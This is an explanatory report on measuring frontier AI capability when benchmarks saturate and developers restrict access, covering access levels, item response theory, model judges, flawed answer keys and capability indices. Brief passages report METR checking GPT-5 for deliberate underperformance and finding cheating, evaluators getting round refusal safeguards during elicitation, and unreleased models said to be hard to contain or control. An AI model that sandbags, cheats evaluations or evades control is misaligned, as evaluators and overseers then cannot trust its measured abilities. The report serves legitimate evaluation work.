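# Measuring AI capability when benchmarks saturate and models cannot be directly accessed

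## What a capability test needs from the benchmark and from the model

A capability test measures what an AI system can do, not how it tends to behave or how safe it is to use. Most capability tests use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems, called items, with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same questions. The systems tested are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write text and code or operate a computer. The company that trains a model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is its developer. Whoever measures the model is an evaluator, and an evaluator is independent if the developer does not control it. Governments run some independent evaluators, and others are private, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models.

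A capability test needs a benchmark with items that some models solve and others fail, because otherwise the scores cannot distinguish the models. The evaluator also needs enough access to run the model on those items. By late 2026 both had become hard to get. The best models solve nearly everything on many older benchmarks, which evaluators call saturation, and developers keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

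### One test, from items to scores

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes how it builds its tests. The institute often uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and the model has to find it.

The evaluator first chooses the test items. A few challenges from one area of computer security would give a misleading result, since the institute has found that a model's results vary greatly between areas of cyber work. The evaluator also wants a measure of difficulty, which usually means having people attempt the same items. The baseline depends on whether those people are experts or novices and whether they have internet access. METR used human working time as the measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West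 and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then recorded how often models completed them. They used these results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50 per cent.

A language model only takes in and puts out text, so the evaluator connects it to a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions the model uses to attempt the task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and helps the model recover from errors. The evaluator also sets limits on attempts, steps and computing time, and tries to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. The institute rewrites prompts, adjusts settings such as how varied the outputs are, trains the model further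 on similar tasks, and tries to get round safeguards that would make it refuse. It does all this on a separate set of practice items, because tuning on the test items would inflate the score.

Grading is simple when the task is to find a flag, since the model either found it or did not. Programming problems are nearly as easy to grade because an evaluator can run the code and see whether it works, as the computer scientist Lydia Chilton points out in Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* Evaluators can learn more about a model from open-ended questions, but the answers are harder to grade. Experts write a rubric listing what a right answer must contain, and a second language model applies it. The AI Security Institute calibrates these automatic grades against grades from human experts.

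The last step is to compare the score with the human baseline and with other models' scores. The earlier choices can greatly affect this comparison. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 programming problems, a model solves 40 on every attempt, solves each of another 40 in 30% of attempts, and always fails the last 20 because it cannot run its own code. With one attempt per problem, its expected score is 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 52.

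If the evaluator allows four attempts and counts a problem as solved when any attempt is right, the chance of solving each problem in the middle group rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. The group then contributes about 30 points instead of 12, and the score rises to 70. If the model also gets a terminal in which it can run and correct its code, and this lets it solve half of the last 20 problems, the score rises to 80. If the evaluator then notices that the model stops early on long problems, and gains another five points by working out better instructions on practice items, the score has gone from 52 to 85 with the same model. A rival that scored 60 with one attempt and no tools would rank above or below this model, depending on which of this model's scores is reported.

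All of those figures are correct. The lowest is closer to what a casual user would get, and the highest is closer to what a determined, well-funded user could get. For a dangerous capability, evaluators usually need to know the latter. The AI Security Institute concedes that its own methods are far from reliably finding that upper limit. It also treats the amount of tailored effort each model should receive as an open question. This affects any comparison, because a model that an evaluator has spent a month on will tend to beat an equally capable one that got an afternoon.

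### How much of a model an evaluator can reach

An evaluator can vary the harness, the budget and the elicitation only if the developer's arrangements allow it. The access level is how much of a model the evaluator can reach, ranging from published outputs alone to the weights and the company's records. We can usefully distinguish six levels.

At the lowest level of access, outsiders see only the outputs that a developer chooses to publish. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, written for the news site Axios, that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. Published outputs can therefore establish that a model, with whatever help it had, completed a task at least once. They don't give a success rate,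 because outsiders don't see the failures, and they don't show how much computing or human guidance went into the result unless the developer discloses it.

Once the developer does add it, outsiders have the second level, results supplied by the developer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) plots the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models over time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a similar curve from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and remarks that labs rarely share this kind of data. Figures like these can show how one developer's models have changed, and they can in principle cover models that nobody outside the company has used. But however careful the developer is, readers cannot rerun the measurements,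 try another harness, or find out which runs it left out.

A public interface, such as a website, an app or an API, lets evaluators choose their own test items, run several developers' models in the same harness and repeat each run often enough to estimate a rate. This level of access is enough to compare how well different products do a given kind of work. However, evaluators can only start after the product is released. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a commercial product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model could do, and that query limits may leave too few runs for a statistically sound result.

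An interface with extra permissions removes some of these obstacles. The developer may give the evaluator access before release, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, supply a version of the model without refusal training, or show the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The evaluator can then investigate whether a low score reflects inability, refusal, or possibly deliberate underperformance. METR had this kind of access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning indicated that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but also found many cases of cheating.

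An evaluator who can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text can estimate its performance more precisely than by sampling answers repeatedly. An evaluator who can give the model extra training can set a firmer upper bound on its capability. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that an evaluator with three weeks or less can rarely build a harness suited to the model or rerun the tests that failed, so even one with broad access may underestimate the model's capability if the deadline is short.

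The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the model does. An evaluator who has them can watch the calculations inside the model, alter them, and retrain the model toward any goal. The evaluator can then test whether the model has a capability that no prompt has brought out. Access to the weights also helps explain why the model answers as it does, which Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes as often hard or impossible to work out from behaviour alone. Some developers publish their weights, which gives this level of access to anyone with enough computing power. Developers that keep their weights private have reason to worry about theft. Charnock and colleagues discuss one compromise, in which evaluators study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

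Employee-like access extends to people and records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes it as access to processes, systems and data comparable to what the company's own risk teams have. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people involved got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Evaluators with this access can ask which models exist, what staff use them for and whether the published results match the internal ones, none of which they could establish by querying a model. They may not be able to publish everything they learn, however. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from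 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The order of the levels is only approximate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code, training data and internal evaluation results in a separate category from access to the model. This distinction makes sense because someone who has downloaded a model's weights may know nothing about its training data, and a visitor to the company might read every test report without having access to the weights.

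### Internal and released models

An internal model is one that its developer has and may use but has not released. Some internal models are the next product, waiting for tests or safeguards, while others never become products. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared stronger than Mythos, then the top of its range, and said it had no plans to release the model. Staff were using it heavily for coding, for agentic work (long tasks a model carries out by itself) and for generating data. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

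Even a released model can differ from the version inside the company. OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, but that the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would at first go only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A test through the public interface at that point would have measured the restricted product, so a low cyber score would have been weak evidence about the underlying model. A developer may also keep changing a model in the weeks before release, so an evaluator with early access may have tested something slightly different from what customers get.

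The fullest account from late 2026 of the gap between internal and released models is Mills's Axios report of 24 November. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies hold unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release these models safely, and staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

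"Far more powerful" is an insiders' judgement with no units. There is good evidence that a gap exists, because Anthropic had itself disclosed Model 2 and unreleased models at both companies had produced mathematics that anyone can inspect. The size of the gap is much less certain. In August Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from its earlier Opus 4.6 model to Mythos. The stronger language in November could reflect newer models, a different company's models, or just looser wording, and outsiders have no common scale on which to check.

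### Why harder tests do not solve the problem alone

Evaluators can respond to saturation by writing harder tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's November 2026 update then added some tasks that would take people far longer than anything in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the evidence in that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), comes from public models, and harder tasks do not help evaluators measure a model they cannot access.

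Full access to Model 2 did not make up for Anthropic's saturated tests. The company could run any test it liked on the model, but it reported less confidence in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Axios quotes this from the company's risk report.

Each shortage also makes the other harder to fix. To learn whether a new item separates strong models, an evaluator has to run strong models on it. If every model the evaluator can access fails the item, the scores alone can't distinguish a very hard item from a broken one, such as one with a missing file or a wrong answer key. A human expert can check a task that takes a day, but checking one that takes months is slow and expensive, and the evaluator can't access the company's model that could settle the question quickly.

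Outside evaluators do sometimes get access to internal models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment window was four weeks, so the exercise would not have covered an internal model trained in April. The companies took part by choice, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion.

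## Why a fixed set of problems stops separating strong systems

Saturation would be a problem even for an evaluator with full access to every model, because it follows from the way a score depends on ability. Statisticians who study exams describe this with item response theory. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability and each item has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. With θ for ability and b for difficulty, the formula is

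P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves that item half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it solves the item 73% of the time, rising to 95% at three units and 99% at five. Beyond that, even a large gain in ability barely changes the score.

An item's statistical information is how much one answer to it narrows down the estimate of the test-taker's ability. In this model the information equals P(1 − P). It peaks at 0.25, when the test-taker has an even chance of solving the item, and falls to 0.0475 when the chance is 95% and to 0.0099 when it is 99%. An evaluator needs about five items that a system solves 95% of the time, or about 25 that it solves 99% of the time, to learn as much as from one item that it solves half the time. An item that a system solves only 5% of the time is as uninformative as one that it solves 95% of the time.

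Real benchmarks are messier than this formula, because models can guess on multiple-choice questions and a benchmark may mix several abilities that don't improve together. But any score with a maximum has to flatten out as it nears that maximum, so the basic problem doesn't depend on the formula's details.

### The same gap on middling and easy items

Suppose two models whose abilities differ by 0.53 units both take a benchmark of 200 equally difficult items. If the items are of middling difficulty, the weaker model solves 50% of them and the stronger one 63%. The standard error of a score, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. This is about 3.5 percentage points for each model and 4.9 for the difference between them, so the 13-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors. If the two models were equally able, chance would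 produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

On 200 easy items, the same difference in ability produces scores of 95% and 97%. The standard error of the difference is smaller, about 2.0 points, but the gap has shrunk much more and is now only about 1.0 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly three times in ten. The evaluator would need about 1,300 easy items to separate these models as well as 200 middling ones do.

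Both models attempt the same items, so the evaluator can do a little better by comparing them item by item. The weaker model fails ten items and the stronger one fails six. In the best case for the evaluator, the stronger model fails only items that the weaker one also fails, so their results differ on four items, all in the stronger model's favour. If each of those items were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time, so this still isn't convincing evidence.

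### Wrong answer keys and leaked items

The calculation so far assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of the 200 items, the grader rejects six of a perfect model's correct answers, and it scores 97%. An evaluator who sees that score can't tell whether the model has anything left to learn. A weaker model can also gain on a stronger one by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes other faults that distort scores, such as ambiguous questions, logical inconsistencies and formatting errors that lead a grader to mark correct answers wrong.

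These faults can be common even in expensive benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with support from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch eventually found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. If every error had made the grader reject a correct answer, no model could have honestly scored above 58%. Scores rose on the corrected version, but the order of the models stayed much the same.

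FrontierMath may be unusual mainly because someone checked it so thoroughly and published the result. Epoch also grades benchmarks for quality, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report its verdicts on eight benchmarks in *The Epoch Brief*: one verified, three flawed, and four that it lacked enough information to judge.

Leaked items raise scores instead. If a model's training data contained the test items or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to work them out. A model that has memorized a fraction c of the items and solves the others at rate p scores c + (1 − c)p. On the middling items above, the weaker model would have to memorize 26% of the benchmark to match the stronger one, since 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63. On the easy items it needs only four leaked answers, provided they are among the ten it would otherwise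 get wrong. So a leak that would hardly affect a comparison in the middle of the scale can determine which model scores higher at the top.

Answer-key errors give evaluators one way to detect leaks. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that scores 99% must have matched some of the wrong answers, and the most likely explanation is that it was exposed to the key.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write an item's power to discriminate between leading models as φ(θ − c)(1 − z). Here θ is the item's difficulty (not the test-taker's ability, as above), c is the capability of the leading models, and φ peaks when the two are equal. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and covers both leaks and the less blatant case in which developers tune their models to a benchmark's format or scoring rule. For most items, both factors shrink over time, because models improve and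 items circulate. Esposito and Zhang expect hard items to leak less than easy ones, because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer people see them. Most of the remaining information in an old benchmark would then come from a few hard, unleaked items, but the headline score averages them with all the others.

### How much a model judge can save

Evaluators save experts' time by using a second model to judge open-ended answers. But when a new model is the best available, the judge is usually weaker than the model it grades. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much such a judge can help.

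An evaluator who trusts the judge's grades can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 10 others right, and model B gets the 80 and 15 others right. The judge grades against its own answers, so it marks the extra correct answers wrong and gives credit for mistakes it shares with a model. It scores A at 80 + 10 = 90 and B at 80 + 5 = 85, although their true scores are 90 and 95. Dorner and colleagues show that this reversal happens whenever the models answer yes-or-no questions and are right on everything the judge gets right.

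A judge that agrees with human experts on 95% of answers may still rank leading models incorrectly. It could in principle raise one model's score by five points and lower another's by five. Without further assumptions, its rankings are reliable only when the models' true scores differ by more than ten points, and leading models usually differ by less.

The natural remedy is to correct the judge using a small sample of answers graded by experts. The evaluator averages the judge's scores over a large number of answers, then adds the average difference between the experts' scores and the judge's scores on the sample. This gives the right result on average, and its precision depends on the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores. At best, the judge multiplies the effective number of expert grades by 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better under the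 same conditions. They also prove that if the judge grades correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, then ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most 2. An evaluator who would need 1,000 expert grades without a judge therefore still needs at least 500 with one, however many answers the judge grades.

The savings were usually smaller in their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions. With yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier went above 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model.

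The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum multiplier is 4 instead of 2, and it keeps rising as the judge improves. A model judge could therefore save a lot of expert time on tasks whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. But for many of the open-ended questions that evaluators most want to ask, checking an answer is not much easier than producing one. For example, telling a good research plan from a merely plausible one may take nearly as much skill as writing a good one.

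### How many benchmarks have saturated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and kept those with clear scoring and reasonably current results. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are tied far below that limit, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. They give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation.

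Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the error due to chance. With s₁ for the best score, s₅ for the fifth-best and n for the number of items, the steps are:

- m = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default
- SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- S = e^(−R²)

The index S is close to 1 when the five scores are bunched together and close to 0 when they are spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. They found 29 of the 60 benchmarks at 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

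An ordinary standard error would set m to the full number of items (α = 1). Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. The benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would come out as unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

This choice has a big effect on the results. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a benchmark of 400 items and the fifth-best scores 93%. With the default setting, m is 20, the standard error is 7.5 points, R is 0.27 and the index is about 0.93, which is very high saturation. If all 400 items count, the same scores give a standard error of 1.7 points, an R of 1.19 and an index of about 0.24, which Akhtar and colleagues label as low.

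Neither label matches the usual statistical test. A gap of 1.19 standard errors is too small to separate the best model from the fifth-best, so "low" is misleading. With the default setting, though, a 400-item benchmark still rates as highly saturated when the gap is as large as 2.7 ordinary standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference. Setting α = 1, which counts every item, can only lower the index, so the figure of 29 would probably be smaller.

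The discount is still partly justified, because leaderboard scores also vary with the harness and the prompts, and the ordinary standard error doesn't include this variation. But a square root is a rather arbitrary way to account for it.

When Akhtar and colleagues counted the full test size in a sensitivity check, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks kept the same label. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

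The index also does not fully match the definition, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling and does not measure whether models are near the true one. Five models tied at 30% would therefore get a high index value. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that estimates of the true ceiling are rarely available.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of those released within the past 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. The other was test size, with larger benchmarks less saturated. Some of that effect is automatic, because the formula for saturation includes the number of items. Building larger tests is still good advice, since more items make a test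 more precise, but this can't be counted as a finding of the study.

The study's most surprising claim is that keeping test items private does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample that small could easily miss a large benefit, so it's more accurate to say that the study found no evidence that secrecy helps. Secrecy stops models from memorising the answers, but a model good enough to solve the items will saturate a private test too.

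Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. This fits the theory, since experts can write items closer to the limit of what models can do. But the groups also differed in age, and the study could not fully separate the two effects.

### SWE-bench Verified and the public cyber tests

SWE-bench Verified has several of these problems. Each item comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model gets the code and a description of the issue and has to write a fix that passes a set of tests it can't see. OpenAI helped create the Verified version because some tasks in the original were impossible.

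The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months, after much faster gains earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

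Some tests were too narrow. In a task from the pylint project, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions. If a model writes an equally good function under another name, the tests stop with an import error and don't get as far as checking what the code does. Other tests were too wide. A task from the mathematics library sympy comes from a change that fixed three separate problems, but the description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

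Multiplying the two percentages shows that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks have flawed tests. A model that solved every task properly but failed those tests would score no more than about 84%. The best model already scores 80.9%, which leaves about three points for measuring further progress. The benchmark is therefore much closer to saturation than the apparent stagnation well short of 100% suggested.

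A model can score above 84% by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original fix. OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had been trained on the code and fixes, which are public. A score well above 84% would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could come from better programming or from better memory of these particular projects. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because its own models compete on this benchmark, but the tasks and tests are public, so anyone can check the examples.

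Public tests of hacking skill lost their value at about the same time. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, describes the older ones as narrow puzzles, such as a scripted break-in or a search for old bugs that were not in the model's training data. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered the tests "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so Slater benefits if its agents seem formidable. He was also describing models running in Armadin's own harness, and other users of the same models might have done worse.

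US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Classified test items should be less likely to leak, but they will still saturate if they are too easy.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

Saturation does the most damage when an evaluator wants to show that a model lacks a capability. Developers' safety policies often depend on showing this. For example, a company may argue that it can release a model because the model failed tests that anyone able to carry out a serious cyberattack would pass. A saturated test provides little support for this argument because models fail hardly any of its problems.

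In the one-parameter model, if a system solves all 200 items in a benchmark, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 98.5%. This puts its ability at least 4.2 units above the items' difficulty. The score sets no upper limit, because every higher ability fits a perfect score at least as well. METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was also only a lower bound.

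Evaluators can write harder items, but pessimists doubt that they can keep up with improving models. The human baselines alone are expensive. Timing two experts on each of 60 new tasks, at 40 hours per task, would take 4,800 hours of specialist work. At $150 an hour, that is $720,000, not including the cost of writing and checking the tasks. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of an item rises at an increasing rate as models improve, because fewer people can write one that is hard enough. This is plausible, but they assume it in their model rather than measure it, and their supporting data on experts' pay come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts. They add that whoever builds a good benchmark will tend to spend too little on it, because they get only part of its value to society.

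Time may be a bigger constraint than money. A benchmark that takes six months to build can saturate before it is finished. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than evaluators have of how to build meaningful tests of the best models.

Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks, is more optimistic. On its podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski conceded that costs are rising but argued that the benefits are rising too, because it is more important to know what a powerful system can do than a weak one. If every other benchmark were saturated, he said, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, estimated that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in late 2023, lasted about two years, through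 the arrival of models trained to reason at length. He suggested that builders reduce the risk of wasted work by first releasing a few items near the hard end to see whether models can already solve them.

Burnham also thinks a benchmark can be useful even if it is saturated on release, because it turns a vague impression that models have improved into a definite list of things they can do. Adamczewski's MirrorCode benchmark, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, is a partial example. He had expected the tasks to be very hard, but models could solve many of the early ones before the release, including a program with about 16,000 lines of code that he guessed would take an engineer several weeks. This result was informative, but it did not set an upper limit on what models can do.

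In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI describes the classic benchmark as text-only, short enough for an expert to finish in a few hours at most, easy to grade, and made up of problems that experts could solve better than models. It accepts that this combination no longer works and suggests dropping at least one of the four constraints. To test models on images, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which seemed to take people well under half an hour. For output that is hard to grade, Epoch AI recommends using institutions that already judge human work, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions. Evaluators can also drop the requirement that experts do better than models by setting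 optimisation tasks with no top score or problems that nobody has solved.

Results since then support both sides. The May article suggested card-based games as a promising source of longer tests. Mantell and Stewart reported that by October the best models had gone, in six months, from struggling with the card game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty. Evaluators would now have to raise the difficulty to keep the game a hard test. In the same issue, Epoch reported giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the group's jobs. Messy tasks like these could therefore still measure progress, though they are harder to grade.

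Epoch AI is probably right that evaluators can keep building tests that separate strong models as long as models fail some useful tasks. Such tests are enough to compare models, but ruling out a dangerous capability requires a failure on a task that a model with that capability would pass. A model that can't match furniture parts to a diagram may still be able to hack into a bank. If the tests are no longer easy to grade, the limit on model judges applies again, and if experts no longer outperform models on them, there is no human score to help evaluators judge how reassuring a failure is. Evaluators also have to show that a failure reflects inability rather than weak elicitation. The pessimists' conclusion is too strong for benchmarks in general, but Epoch AI's reply doesn't really answer it for upper bounds on the most worrying capabilities.

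### What rankings can still show

Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who co-wrote the result on model judges, thinks that benchmarks were never good at measuring absolute ability. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models. The evidence comes from image recognition. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the rankings held up even though the same test images were reused far more often than statistical theory allows. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of the same size that used noisy web data and was designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy scores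 do not generally carry over in this way, even between similar datasets.

The FrontierMath correction fits this pattern, since fixing 42% of the problems changed the models' scores much more than their ranking. That helps someone choosing between two models, but it is of little use to a regulator who needs to know whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the saturation study, makes a similar distinction in *Compass and certificate*, arguing that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use.

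Hardt doubts that language-model rankings are as stable as the ImageNet ones. Every entrant in the ImageNet competition trained on the same data, whereas language models train on different and mostly undisclosed selections from the internet, so one model's training data may have prepared it better for the test. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.52. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.52 means that two typical benchmarks agree on the order of about 76% of pairs. Agreement is probably lower among only the strongest models, because their scores are closer together.

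Combining many tasks into a single ranking adds another kind of instability. Suppose two models are ranked by their average position on three tasks. Model A's positions are 1, 1 and 2, and model B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A leads. Then two weak models join, and they come last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's positions become 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt notes that this happens on popular multi-task benchmarks, and that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

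Hardt proposes correcting for unequal preparation by giving every model the same extra training on the relevant type of task before testing it. This takes much less computing than training each model from scratch, but the evaluator needs either the weights or a developer that permits the training.

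## Scales built from many tests

A benchmark separates the models of its period until it saturates, and the next one has a new scale and mostly new models. A few models are usually tested on both, which lets statisticians link the two sets of results. A capability index links dozens of benchmarks this way and gives each model a single ability score. METR's time horizon puts very short and very long tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take people. People often use both measures to summarize AI progress in general, but both ran into problems in 2026.

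### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The best-known public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses item response theory, but treats each whole benchmark as if it were a single item. Each model has an ability θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores climb as ability rises. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

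Epoch AI built the first version from results it already had for about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, so it didn't have to run any new tests. It then used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing the scores.

The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, model A may have been tested only on an old, easy benchmark, model C only on a newer, harder one, and model B on both.

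| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

If both slopes are 1, the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty is ln(score / (1 − score)). The comparison then takes three steps:

- On the old benchmark, A's gap is 0 and B's is about 2, so B is 2 units above A.
- On the new benchmark, B's gap is about −1 and C's is about 1, so C is 2 units above B.
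- C is therefore 4 units above A.

With A's ability set to 0, the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and the new one a difficulty of 3. The formula also predicts the missing scores. C would get about 98% on the old benchmark, and A would get about 5% on the new one.

The slopes can greatly change the estimated gaps between models. If the new benchmark's slope were 2, the same scores of 27% and 73% would put C only 1 unit above B and 3 units above A. The four scores in the table fit either slope equally well, so Epoch needs more models that took both tests to determine the slope. For example, a fourth model that scores 73% on the old benchmark should score about 12% on the new one if the slope there is 1, and about 5% if it is 2.

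The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so a model with 150 points is not 50% more capable than one with 100. Epoch now fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. An earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*).

C's lead over A still holds after every new model scores 99% on the old benchmark, so the scale remains useful after the tests it was built from saturate. But the harder benchmark has to be added before the linking models get close to the ceiling on the old one. Going from 98% to 99% corresponds to a gain of 0.70 units of ability, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%, so a few errors in the answer key can badly distort the comparison near the ceiling.

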